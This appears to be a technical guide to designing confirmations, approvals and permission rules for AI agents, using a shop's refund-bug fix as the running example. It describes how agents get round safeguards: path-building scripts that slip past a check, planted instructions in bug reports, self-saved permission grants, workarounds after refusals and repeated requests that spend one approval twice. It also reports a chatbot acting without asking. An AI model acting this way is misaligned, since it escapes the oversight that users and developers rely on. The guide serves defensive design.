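In a draft classification of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, 115 tools were irreversible and only 49 were restorable or compensable. Most of the rest had no effects to undo. The labels are uncertain, because a co-author who reviewed a sample with AI assistance agreed with only 75 of 148 and usually chose a more severe class when they disagreed. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that what an agent does with its tools can be undone.

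A command that reverses an action may not undo all the harm it caused. If an agent charges a customer by mistake, the shop can refund the money, but the customer may already have overdrawn their account. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes that an undo screen mark the effects it can't reverse, so that the user doesn't mistake a partial recovery for a complete one.

### Why restoring files does not restore the agent

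After the runtime restores the files, the agent's conversation may still describe changes that no longer exist. Planarian keeps the conversation and adds a note describing the restored state and the outcome of the earlier attempt. Deleting the outdated part of the conversation would remove the confusion, but the agent would forget what went wrong and might repeat the mistake.

The agent may also have saved notes for future sessions, and Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a complete rollback has to remove notes from the abandoned work. Some servers keep the model's processed version of a conversation to save time. Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that discarded text could still influence later decisions unless the server rebuilt that version.

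If the runtime restores an earlier conversation, the agent can lose the record of a message it sent or a refund it paid, and repeat the action. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system called Crab that prevents this by returning the saved response when the agent repeats a completed action. For payments, the application should keep each refund's idempotency key outside the state that a rollback restores, so that a repeated refund carries the same key.

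### Staging the refund fix

The developer doesn't need a special file system for the refund bug, because the agent already works in a fresh copy of the repository and can't write to the developer's other files. If the work goes badly, the developer can delete the copy. If it goes well, the code-hosting tool saves the changes on a new branch and opens a pull request. Files that Git doesn't track stay behind in the copy, and the developer can list them with `git status --ignored` before deleting it.

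Only merging changes the shop's main version, but pushing the branch can't always be fully undone. Colleagues can read the code at once, and the push may start automatic tests on another machine. If those tests can access live keys, so can the agent's unreviewed code. The developer therefore sets up the tests to use test credentials for the agent's branches.

`refund_test` already uses the payment provider's test account. The developer adds a made-up customer with an email address the shop controls, because the shop's software might send a real confirmation message even though no money moves. After the agent tries a £30 refund, the test account should show one refund of £30 to `acct_1042`.

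If the shop later wants an agent to propose real refunds, the agent could add the order, account and amount to a queue, and a separate program could pay the refund once a person approves it. That program should repeat the per-call check immediately before paying, since somebody else may have refunded the order in the meantime.

The developer can test this setup by asking the agent to edit one file, delete another, create a file that Git ignores and make a test refund. Deleting the copy should discard all the file changes and leave the original repository untouched. The refund will remain in the provider's test account, and the developer has to clear it separately.

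## Deciding which actions need a person's confirmation

Staging lets the developer review most of the refund fix once, at the end. But an action that takes effect immediately, such as posting a public reply to a customer, needs a decision before it runs. Under a permission rule, the runtime runs the action, asks a person or refuses it. People who see many requests tend to approve them without much thought, so asking about everything is not a safe default. The developer should have the runtime ask only when a person could reasonably answer either yes or no.

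### Five questions about an action

1. Can the shop undo it, including all its effects?
2. How much does it affect? The same command can delete one file or a whole folder. If the runtime can't tell which, the developer should assume the larger amount.
3. Who outside the team sees it?
4. Does it spend money or widen access? Installing software and opening a network address both widen access.
5. Did the user ask for exactly this? A request to fix the refund bug covers editing the code, but not paying the customer who reported it.

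In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants' decisions about permissions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running and their familiarity with the agent. Familiarity deserves the least weight in a rule, because an agent that has behaved well for months can still follow a planted instruction.

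The developer can turn the answers into a decision by applying three rules in order:

- Refuse the action if the task doesn't need it and a mistake would be serious, or if nobody in the session has the authority to approve it.
- Run it if the task needs it, the shop can easily undo it, it affects little, and it neither spends money nor widens access. If other people will see it, the user must also have asked for exactly that action.
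- Ask about everything else.

Six actions from the refund task come out as follows.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | What does it affect? | Who sees it? | Money or access? | Did the user ask for it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the refund code | Yes | The agent's copy | Nobody | No | Part of the task | Run |
| Make a £30 refund with `refund_test` | Yes | A made-up customer | Nobody | Test money only | Part of the task | Run |
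| Open the pull request | Mostly | One new branch | Colleagues | No | Yes, exactly | Run |
| Download a new library | Partly | Whatever the installer can reach | The download site | Widens access | No | Ask |
| Reply to a customer's public bug report | Not once people have read it | One discussion | Anyone | No | No | Ask |
| Pay a real refund | With difficulty | One customer | The customer | Spends money | No | Refuse |

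Some of these decisions depend on the setup. The agent can safely open the pull request without asking because its branches use test credentials. The developer could install the library before the session so that the agent doesn't need to ask about it. If the shop later lets an agent propose real refunds, the decision changes from refuse to ask, and the person who answers must have authority to spend the shop's money.

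The fifth question is the hardest to automate. A runtime can check a call against a list of permitted tools and values, but it can't determine whether an unexpected action is what the user meant. The developer therefore has to answer this question for each kind of action when writing the rules, and set unclear cases to "ask".

### Where to put the confirmation

A person can confirm single actions, or confirm the work at certain stages.

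| Place | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | A wrong call before it runs | Constant interruptions |
| Each crossing of the sandbox boundary | Access to other files or the network | Misses mistakes inside the sandbox and tools that run outside it |
| A plan before work starts | A misunderstood task | The agent may have to depart from the plan |
| A checkpoint midway | An early mistake, before more work depends on it | Comes too late for actions that have already taken effect |
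| The final result | Mistakes visible in the finished work | A wrong turn at the start can waste the whole run |

Asking for confirmation when an action would leave the sandbox suits coding well, because most of the work happens inside the project. However, the boundary must be reliably enforced. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes how its coding agent, Vibe Code, asks before a tool reaches outside the working folder. For shell commands, Vibe checks only the paths written in the command, so a script that builds a path as it runs can get past the check. An operating-system sandbox would still block that access.

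When the task is unclear or the code is unfamiliar, Mistral recommends agreeing on a plan before granting wider access. Approving the plan can't replace checking individual actions, because the plan doesn't contain the exact commands, recipients or amounts.

For the refund bug, the developer lets the agent work freely in its copy, has the runtime require approval before any download and reviews the pull request at the end. It's also worth having the agent stop once it has a diagnosis. Reading a short diagnosis takes a minute, and if it's wrong, everything the agent does next will probably be wasted.

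### Does checking midway save time?

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to calculate when an agent should stop for a check. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is correct, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

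*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time the check takes, *D* the time to find the mistake, *F* the time to explain the fix and *R* the time the agent needs to redo the work. *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k*. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* that gives the smallest total.

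Waiting longer between confirmations means fewer checks but a greater chance that there will be an error to find and repair. For example, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with an assumed success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checkpoints set by the model and once with a check only at the end.

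Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent made an early error and 2% when the error came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

These results are good evidence for checking early in a long task when the agent is likely to make mistakes. They are weaker evidence for checking a reliable agent this way, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With an agent that usually succeeds, many of the checks would only take up time. The experiment also compared checkpoints only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show whether checkpoints work better than a good plan review or a question at the sandbox boundary.

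The formula counts only time, so it can't account for irreversible actions such as sending an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A developer should first use the five questions to decide which actions need those checks, then use the formula only to decide how often to review the rest.

### What coding agents do

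Vibe is typical of current practice in offering several levels of confirmation. Its default mode accepts file edits but asks before shell commands and other sensitive tools. A stricter mode asks before every tool, and a looser one has a model judge which calls are safe enough to run. The most permissive mode runs everything, and Mistral recommends it only in disposable environments. Vibe also normally asks before reading or editing a `.env` file, even when the user has set the file tool to "always" run, but it doesn't ask if the file's path is on the tool's list of permitted paths.

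A setting's name may not describe what the product does. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but the chatbot sometimes approved an action itself. In one case it created an email draft without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. This was reasonable because a draft is easy to delete, but the user had chosen a setting whose name suggested that the chatbot would ask first. Codex made the difference between asking the user and automatic review clearer by putting automatic review under a separate setting, which was off by default.

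### Purchases, messages and logins in browser agents

An agent that works through a browser is harder to control with permission rules than one that calls tools with named arguments, because a mouse click may buy something, send a message or delete a file. The runtime receives the position of the click and has to infer its effect from the page.

*MobileGrail* (2026), a study of safety checks for agents that operate phones, describes an app in which tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation box, while tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the item at once. A check that waits for another screen would come too late to stop the item being shared. If the runtime can't determine whether a click is final, it should treat the click as final and ask a person to confirm it.

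Makers of browser agents have relied heavily on the model to recognise when an action needs confirmation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early browser agent, lists refusals of high-risk tasks, confirmation before critical actions and active monitoring. Some agents also stop at logins and payments because they lack the user's details. This was the usual reason for a pause when Zhou and colleagues tested nine agent systems, and users could not tell from such a pause whether the work so far was correct.

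OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports test results for confirmations during computer use. OpenAI puts the confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the prompt, and trains the models to follow it. Developers can also supply their own policy. The family's three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, scored as follows, where 1.00 is the best possible score.

| Kind of action | Sol | Terra | Luna |
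|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| High-stakes communication | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| General confirmation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

These high scores measure how well a model follows an instruction. If 0.98 means that the model handled 98% of cases correctly, an agent that makes hundreds of purchases would still get several wrong. Relying on the model to follow an instruction is therefore a poor substitute for a payment service that requires a person's approval. The scores for general confirmation have also barely changed since GPT-5.2, which scored 0.94.

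The newer GPT-6 Astra seems safer in this respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browser and workplace tests. OpenAI's developer guide adds that Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and may therefore stop where a user expects it to continue. The model chooses when to ask these questions, and the runtime will not block the action if it doesn't ask, so developers shouldn't mistake them for approval requests.

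A runtime could ask the model to reconsider just before a final click. *SEAM* (2026) tested this by recreating the exact moment when computer-use agents were about to submit something and asking them to answer SUBMIT or STOP. The question reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and lowered performance on harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

Asking the agent to check its own action reduced harmful submissions by 17 to 27 points when the fact that made the action harmful appeared on the final page, but made almost no difference when the agent had read that fact several steps earlier, in the email containing the request. A self-check takes little extra work, so it is worth adding, but it can't replace a person's confirmation. The person would probably need to see the earlier fact too, because in such cases the final page alone doesn't reveal the problem.

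Some products have had no user-controlled confirmation. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The browser freely opened Gmail, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for such access. OpenAI may have since closed this gap. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that OpenAI now describes controls over which websites and apps an agent can use and when a person must confirm a consequential action. A company should first set the list of sites an agent can use, because an agent that can't open the bank's website can't make a transfer there that someone would need to confirm.

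### When users write their own rules

Rules that users write in advance should reduce interruptions while keeping users in control. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went further, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

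One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

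| Result | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules answered fewer requests than those who approved every action, but they also blocked less overreach, by 20.1 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, though that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The saving in total time was also too small to be statistically reliable.

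The rules offered little protection because most of them left the decision until the agent made a request. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

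It's less clear why this group approved more at the time of the request. Its members saw only the requests that their own "ask" rules produced, so their approval rates aren't directly comparable with the other groups'. The simulated day also had no real consequences, and members may have welcomed some overreach. For example, all 31 people in this group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it.

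The experiment used four broad categories, which leave little room for a sensible "allow" or "never", so it doesn't show that written rules are useless. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for. The developer's rules for the refund bug can be much narrower because they cover one task and name particular tools. The lesson for the five questions is to choose "refuse" for any risky action the task doesn't need, instead of choosing "ask" because it feels cautious.

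### When nobody is there to answer

An agent that asks for approval during an unattended run could wait all night for an answer. The runtime shouldn't treat the lack of an answer as approval, so the safest response is to refuse the action immediately. When a script runs Mistral's Vibe without a person present, Vibe denies every call that needs approval. A user can override this with a setting that approves every call, but Mistral recommends that setting only inside a sandbox.

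Joshi advises stating in the refusal that nobody was present to confirm the action and that it did not happen. Otherwise the model may treat the refusal as an ordinary error and look for another way to perform the action. The agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the person's answer, and list what it couldn't do in its final report. For example, if the agent needs a new library at 2 a.m., it can still write a test that reproduces the refund bug and leave the download for the developer to consider in the morning.

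Tenten, a digital agency, describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The agent can ask a question, continue with unrelated work and make reasonable assumptions about routine details, but it waits for an answer before making consequential choices. The runtime should still enforce the refusals, because the model may misjudge which choices are consequential.

A scheduled task that continues an earlier conversation needs particular care because it may inherit approvals given there. Suppose a developer approves a reply to one customer's bug report in the afternoon, and that night a scheduled run reads a new report containing planted instructions to post customer details. If the afternoon's approval still applied, the run could post a reply containing those details with nobody watching. The developer approved one reply after reading one report, which is no evidence that they would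 approve another.

Joshi therefore argues that the runtime should decide separately for each turn whether a person is present. A turn is all the work that follows one starting message, and it counts as watched only if the person sent that message. Marking the whole conversation as watched would let a single message give the person's authority to every later run. The same problem arises if the runtime's own reminders inherit the previous turn's status, or if an agent can schedule another run with wider permissions. Joshi reached these rules mainly by reasoning and has not fully tested them, but they follow the same logic as Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing an earlier check.

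Michael and Roesner found that reopening an old session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, restored that session's permissions, while new sessions started without earlier permissions. A scheduled task should therefore start a new session with its own permissions.

The drawback is that some automated jobs will stop working until somebody redesigns them. If a nightly task needs an action every time it runs, the developer can write a narrow allow rule for that task in advance, such as one that allows downloads of one named library from one address. This differs from inheriting an approval because the developer has considered what the action could do with nobody watching. The scheduled task must not be able to change the rule or add others.

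The developer can test this with the library download, using a fresh copy of the repository each time. When the developer types the request, the runtime should prompt for confirmation, and the developer approves it once. When the scheduler or another agent sends the same request, the runtime should refuse it immediately, without downloading anything.

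## What an approval request should show and what an approval covers

While fixing the refund bug, the agent asks to run `make test-deps`, a project command that downloads a library for the tests. The developer is at the keyboard to answer, but can't tell from the command which library it downloads, where the library comes from or what its installer does. The runtime has to show enough for the developer to decide, and it also needs an exact definition of what a "yes" allows.

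### What the reviewer needs to see

Claude Code's request to run a shell command shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", followed by the command. Joshi warns that when the model writes the description, a dangerous command can come with a reassuring one. The runtime should therefore begin the request with its own reason for asking, in a separate labelled row, and mark the description as the agent's.

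For the library download, a good request might look like this (the names are invented).

| Part | What the developer sees | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for asking | The command needs the network, which the sandbox blocks | Runtime |
| Requester | Main agent, refund task | Runtime |
| Exact action | `make test-deps`, which installs `coin-rounding` 3.2 | Runtime, from the project's build file |
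| Target | The agent's copy of the repository and the site `packages.example` | Runtime |
| Expected effects | In a trial without the network, the command tried to reach `packages.example` and read no secret files. What the installer will do is unknown | Trial run |
| Can it be undone? | New files: yes, by deleting the copy. Data sent out: no | Runtime |
| Agent's explanation | "I need this library to reproduce the rounding error" | Agent, unverified |

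The request should state what the runtime couldn't determine and name specific targets. If a command deletes `*.log`, for example, the developer needs the list of matching files. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* suggests that the reviewer also ask whether the agent could get the same information with a read-only command first.

Small details of the display can also mislead people. Some invisible characters change the order in which text appears, so Joshi recommends showing them as codes. A phone may not have room for the whole request, so a notification on a locked phone should let the user refuse but not approve. When several requests are open, each needs its own identifier so that the user's answer to one can't approve another they never saw.

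### Why the command alone is not enough

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make` to remove old build files and rebuild a program. In one project this deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and the version history, because what `make clean` does is defined in each project's Makefile.

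The Caper system saves a container's state before running each shell command in it, with no network access. It records what the command does and gives an approver a short summary. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved state. In one case, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read the `.env` file and tried to connect to outside addresses. Caper reduced the full 165 KB record to a 3.4 KB summary that showed both actions.

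Wu and colleagues tested this with a language model as the approver, using 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage and 102 safe versions with the same request and command.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks with a wrongly blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

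Showing the approver a command's predicted effects prevented slightly more harm, but it left the approver too unsure to allow many of the safe commands. This matters for features such as Claude Code's Ctrl+E shortcut, which explains a command and its risks without running it, because the explanation is also a prediction. It can still help someone who doesn't know the command.

The experiment is good evidence that the text of a command leaves out information an approver needs. It doesn't show that people would decide as well as the model did, since a busy developer may not read the summary. A trial run also can't safely test sending an email, and a malicious program could run harmlessly in the trial and cause damage later.

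### What practitioners read and what they want

The study by Salerno and colleagues gives some idea of how much of a request people read. The 18 interviews took place between June and August 2026. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, and two thirds used Claude Code. The researchers then based the survey on the main findings from the interviews. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions, which allowed more than one answer.

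| Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Look more closely at writes, deletions or requests for higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

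The answers suggest that the first few words of a request matter a lot, because many people look only at the file, the command or the title. Respondents probably also overstated how careful they are, since 70.1% claimed in another question to pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The researchers did not watch anyone answer a request. They also recruited volunteers through contacts and social media, so the percentages may not apply to practitioners in general.

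People's willingness to approve depended heavily on what the agent could access. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the request had a clear limit. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it run commands as the system's administrator. For actions a user would never approve, a deny rule is more suitable than an approval request.

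Interviewees also cared whether they could reverse an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether the user can undo the action and how, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. This seems right, although the study didn't test such a design. Of the survey respondents, 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% sometimes cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, so a longer request may not be better.

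### Tying an approval to one action

After the developer approves an action, the action or the situation can change before the runtime carries it out. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* explain how a program can stop an old approval from covering a new action. Before asking for approval, the program writes down the exact action proposed. It then computes a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data changes. The approval contains this hash, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a random number that the program accepts only once.

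The developer could apply this to a public reply to a customer's bug report.

| What the approval records | Value for the reply | Check just before posting |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Hash of the reply's text | The text still gives the same hash |
| Target | One discussion on the public site | The reply will go to that discussion |
| Requester | The agent session working on the refund bug | The same session is asking |
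| Approver | The developer | The developer may approve public replies |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after approval | The time has not passed |
| Conditions | The discussion is open and has no new comments | Both are still true |
| One-time number | A random value | Nobody has used it before |

If any check fails, the runtime posts nothing and prepares a new request. Claude Code makes a narrower check. According to Anthropic, when a tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

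Extra conditions make an approval safer but also cause more interruptions. A sensible list includes only changes that would have altered the developer's answer. A new comment from the customer belongs on the list because it might make the reply wrong, but a change to the site's colour does not.

### One changed grade out of 120

In a UT Austin exercise, an unattended program is ready to publish grades for 120 students. It has a course number, an assignment number, a student count, a proposed expiry time, and hashes of the class list and the file of scores. A teacher approves publication, and then one score changes. The slides give no answer, so the students doing the exercise must decide what should happen.

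The approval should cover all of these details, including the hash of the score file. The hash has changed, so the program must not publish the grades. Checking only the course, the assignment and the student count would miss the problem, because all three are unchanged.

The program also has to recompute that hash from the current file. The approved action contains the old hash, so a program that skipped this step could compare the approved action with itself, find no difference and publish the new scores. UT Austin's code avoids this by comparing the current action with the approved one, and the actual content with the content the person reviewed.

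The program could instead publish a saved copy of the 120 scores the teacher saw. This would stop anyone from tampering with the grades after approval, but if the change was a correction, one student would receive the wrong grade. Stopping to ask again is better. The new request can highlight the changed score and show that the other 119 are the same, so the teacher needs only a few seconds to answer.

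Other changes can invalidate the approval. If one student leaves the course and another joins, the count is still 120 but the hash of the class list changes, so the program should stop. It should also stop if somebody else has already published the grades, even if every hash matches. But if only the teacher's office number has changed, the approval still holds.

### How one approval can run twice

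*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has a user's approval to transfer $500. The runtime issues a token, a digital permit that works once, and the transfer succeeds. The bank's confirmation gets lost, so the agent assumes that the transfer failed and asks again. Because the first token is used up, the runtime issues a second one for the same approval. The agent then uses that approval again to send another $500, even though each token works only once.

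Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a request when they can't be sure whether the action happened. They used 282 high-risk actions and models from three families, simulated four such situations, and ran each combination three times. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs.

| Situation | Runs with a repeated request |
|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
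| Unclear result | 31.0% |
| Delegation to another agent, or a restart | 24.0% |

These situations were designed to encourage retries, so agents will repeat requests much less often in ordinary work, but even a rare repeat is a problem for payments.

The remedy is to count how many times each approval has been used and keep the count in storage that survives a crash. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, does this in three steps.

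1. When the user approves an action, CapLease stores one record for that action and that approval. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record.
2. Before the action runs, CapLease marks one use as prepared. The database makes this change in a single step, so two agents can't both claim the same use. CapLease also creates an idempotency key from the record.
3. When the outside service confirms the action, CapLease marks the use as complete.

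If the program crashes between the second and third steps, it retries with the same key, so the payment service doesn't pay again. For an approval that allows *b* uses, the system aims to guarantee that

*N*(effects) ≤ *N*(started) ≤ *N*(issued) ≤ *b*,

where the three counts are the actions that took effect, the uses that the runtime allowed to start and the uses that it made available. The first inequality depends on the outside service. If the service ignores idempotency keys, a retry can still pay twice, as a control test confirmed.

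CapLease prevented duplicates in 12,000 tests that stopped and restarted the program at different points, as long as the service honoured the keys. An ordinary server database with the same records and rules did equally well, so the shop doesn't need a special kind of token. The shop still needs to recognise when differently worded calls request the same action. Writing rules for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls mistaken for new actions from 13.9% to 0.9%.

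Like the refund's idempotency key, this count belongs outside the conversation because, as Shah and Kathrotia point out, a rollback can cut the conversation short and a retry can replay it. If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should use up the parent's allowance instead of receiving a new one.

### Standing grants

A standing grant deliberately allows repeated use, so its scope matters more than that of a single approval. Joshi describes three widths.

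| Width | Example | What the agent can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | `make test-deps` | Run that command again |
| Pattern | `gh pr view *` | View any pull request the account can open |
| Whole tool | The shell | Run any command that no other rule or sandbox blocks |

The agent can edit the Makefile, so even the exact command could install a different library next week. The developer's approval should therefore cover only this download.

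The runtime should show what a grant covers before saving it. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the request can display everything the choice would allow. If the user chooses it for `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` needs no approval. Codex users can include sample commands in a rule. In an example from OpenAI, a rule for `gh pr view` lists three commands that should match and one that should not. Writing a few samples is a quick way to check whether a pattern is too broad.

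The reason for a grant is also worth recording. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* attaches a short reason to each of the company's own rules, such as "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI." Someone who finds the rule a year later can then judge whether anyone still needs it.

Products differ in how long approvals last. In Claude Code, approval to edit files ends with the session, but a saved rule allowing a shell command applies to all later sessions in the same repository. For the refund bug, the developer should prefer approvals that end with the task and delete any permanent ones when the pull request is ready.

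As with other permission settings, the agent must not be able to change the file that holds the grants. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that runs scientific computing jobs with AI agents and, by default, requires confirmation before an agent changes its own configuration. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode skips such requests, even for changes to its settings folder. Without a sandbox, an agent in that mode could save a grant that still applies after the user returns to a stricter mode.

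*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a prompt telling the agent that one approval does not cover other contexts, but only the runtime can enforce that limit. The runtime also shouldn't automatically turn repeated approvals into a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues found that people sometimes click "allow" out of habit or in a hurry, so repeated approvals are weak evidence that someone wants to stop being asked.

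### What a refusal should tell the agent

Joshi extends the advice about unattended runs to every refusal, recommending that each one identify who or what refused and state that the action did not happen. What the agent should do next depends partly on who or what refused.

| Source of the refusal | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| The developer | Follow the developer's comment, or ask if it is unclear |
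| A deny rule | Stop pursuing that result, including by other means |
| Nobody present | Continue with other work and list the action in the final report |
| A reviewer that ran out of time | Ask again later or ask a person |
| An approval that no longer matches | Prepare a new request with the current details |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when a separate model reviews a request from Codex and refuses it, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a substantially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. The action doesn't run after a timeout either, but Codex reports timeouts separately because they don't show that the action was unsafe.

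A useful explanation of a refusal can also help the agent finish its work. Xu and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks that contained attacks. The agents safely completed 9 of them with plain refusals, 37 with structured reasons and 55 when they also used the reasons to make a new plan.

A person who refuses a request also needs a way to say how much they are ruling out. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest separate choices for refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. In the refund task, the agent may look for another library if told "don't download this library", but not if told "don't add any libraries".

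Claude Code lets users add a comment to most refusals. The agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues. If the user refuses without a comment, the agent normally stops. Users can also attach a comment to an approval, but the model receives it only after the action has run. A developer who wants to write "yes, but only version 3.2" should therefore refuse and ask for a new request with that version.

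The developer can test the approval process with a reply to a discussion on a private test site:

1. Approve the reply, then change one word before the runtime posts it. The runtime should refuse and ask again.
2. Approve another reply and let it expire. The runtime should not post it.
3. Approve a third, then cut the connection just after the site accepts it and restart the runtime. The site should show the reply once.
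4. Refuse a fourth with a comment. The agent should receive the comment, the developer's name and a statement that the runtime did not post the reply.

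## Letting an automatic reviewer decide, and how it compares with people

A clear approval request protects the shop only if the developer reads it. Someone who works with a coding agent all day may answer dozens or even hundreds of requests, and their attention is likely to drop well before the last one. Several companies now let an automatic reviewer, a separate model call, answer most requests instead of the person.

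### How often people approve

Approval fatigue means approving requests with little thought because there are too many of them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users of the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in one week, according to Giri and Raina (2026) in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*.

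A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are for harmless actions such as running the tests, a careful person will approve about 97% of them. Anthropic contrasts the approval rate with the 39% of Claude Code's plans that users reject, which shows that people push back when they have something substantial to read. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates measure different kinds of decisions.

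The number of people who turn off approval requests is better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write any program. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all approval requests, and 13.4% of Kiro's sessions started with the equivalent setting.

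*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. Too many requests can therefore leave people less protected than a few would, because people respond with a rule that removes the important requests along with the trivial ones.

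### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is Claude Code's version of automatic review. Anthropic calls the reviewing model a classifier. An action passes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies its deny and ask rules as usual. Narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, let an action run without review. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would keep the riskiest commands away from the classifier.
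2. Reading files, searching code and editing files inside the project normally need no review. Anthropic exempts these edits because the user can check them through version control.
3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the creation of sub-agents.
4. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word answer without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. Most actions pass.
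5. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reads the same text again and reasons before it decides.
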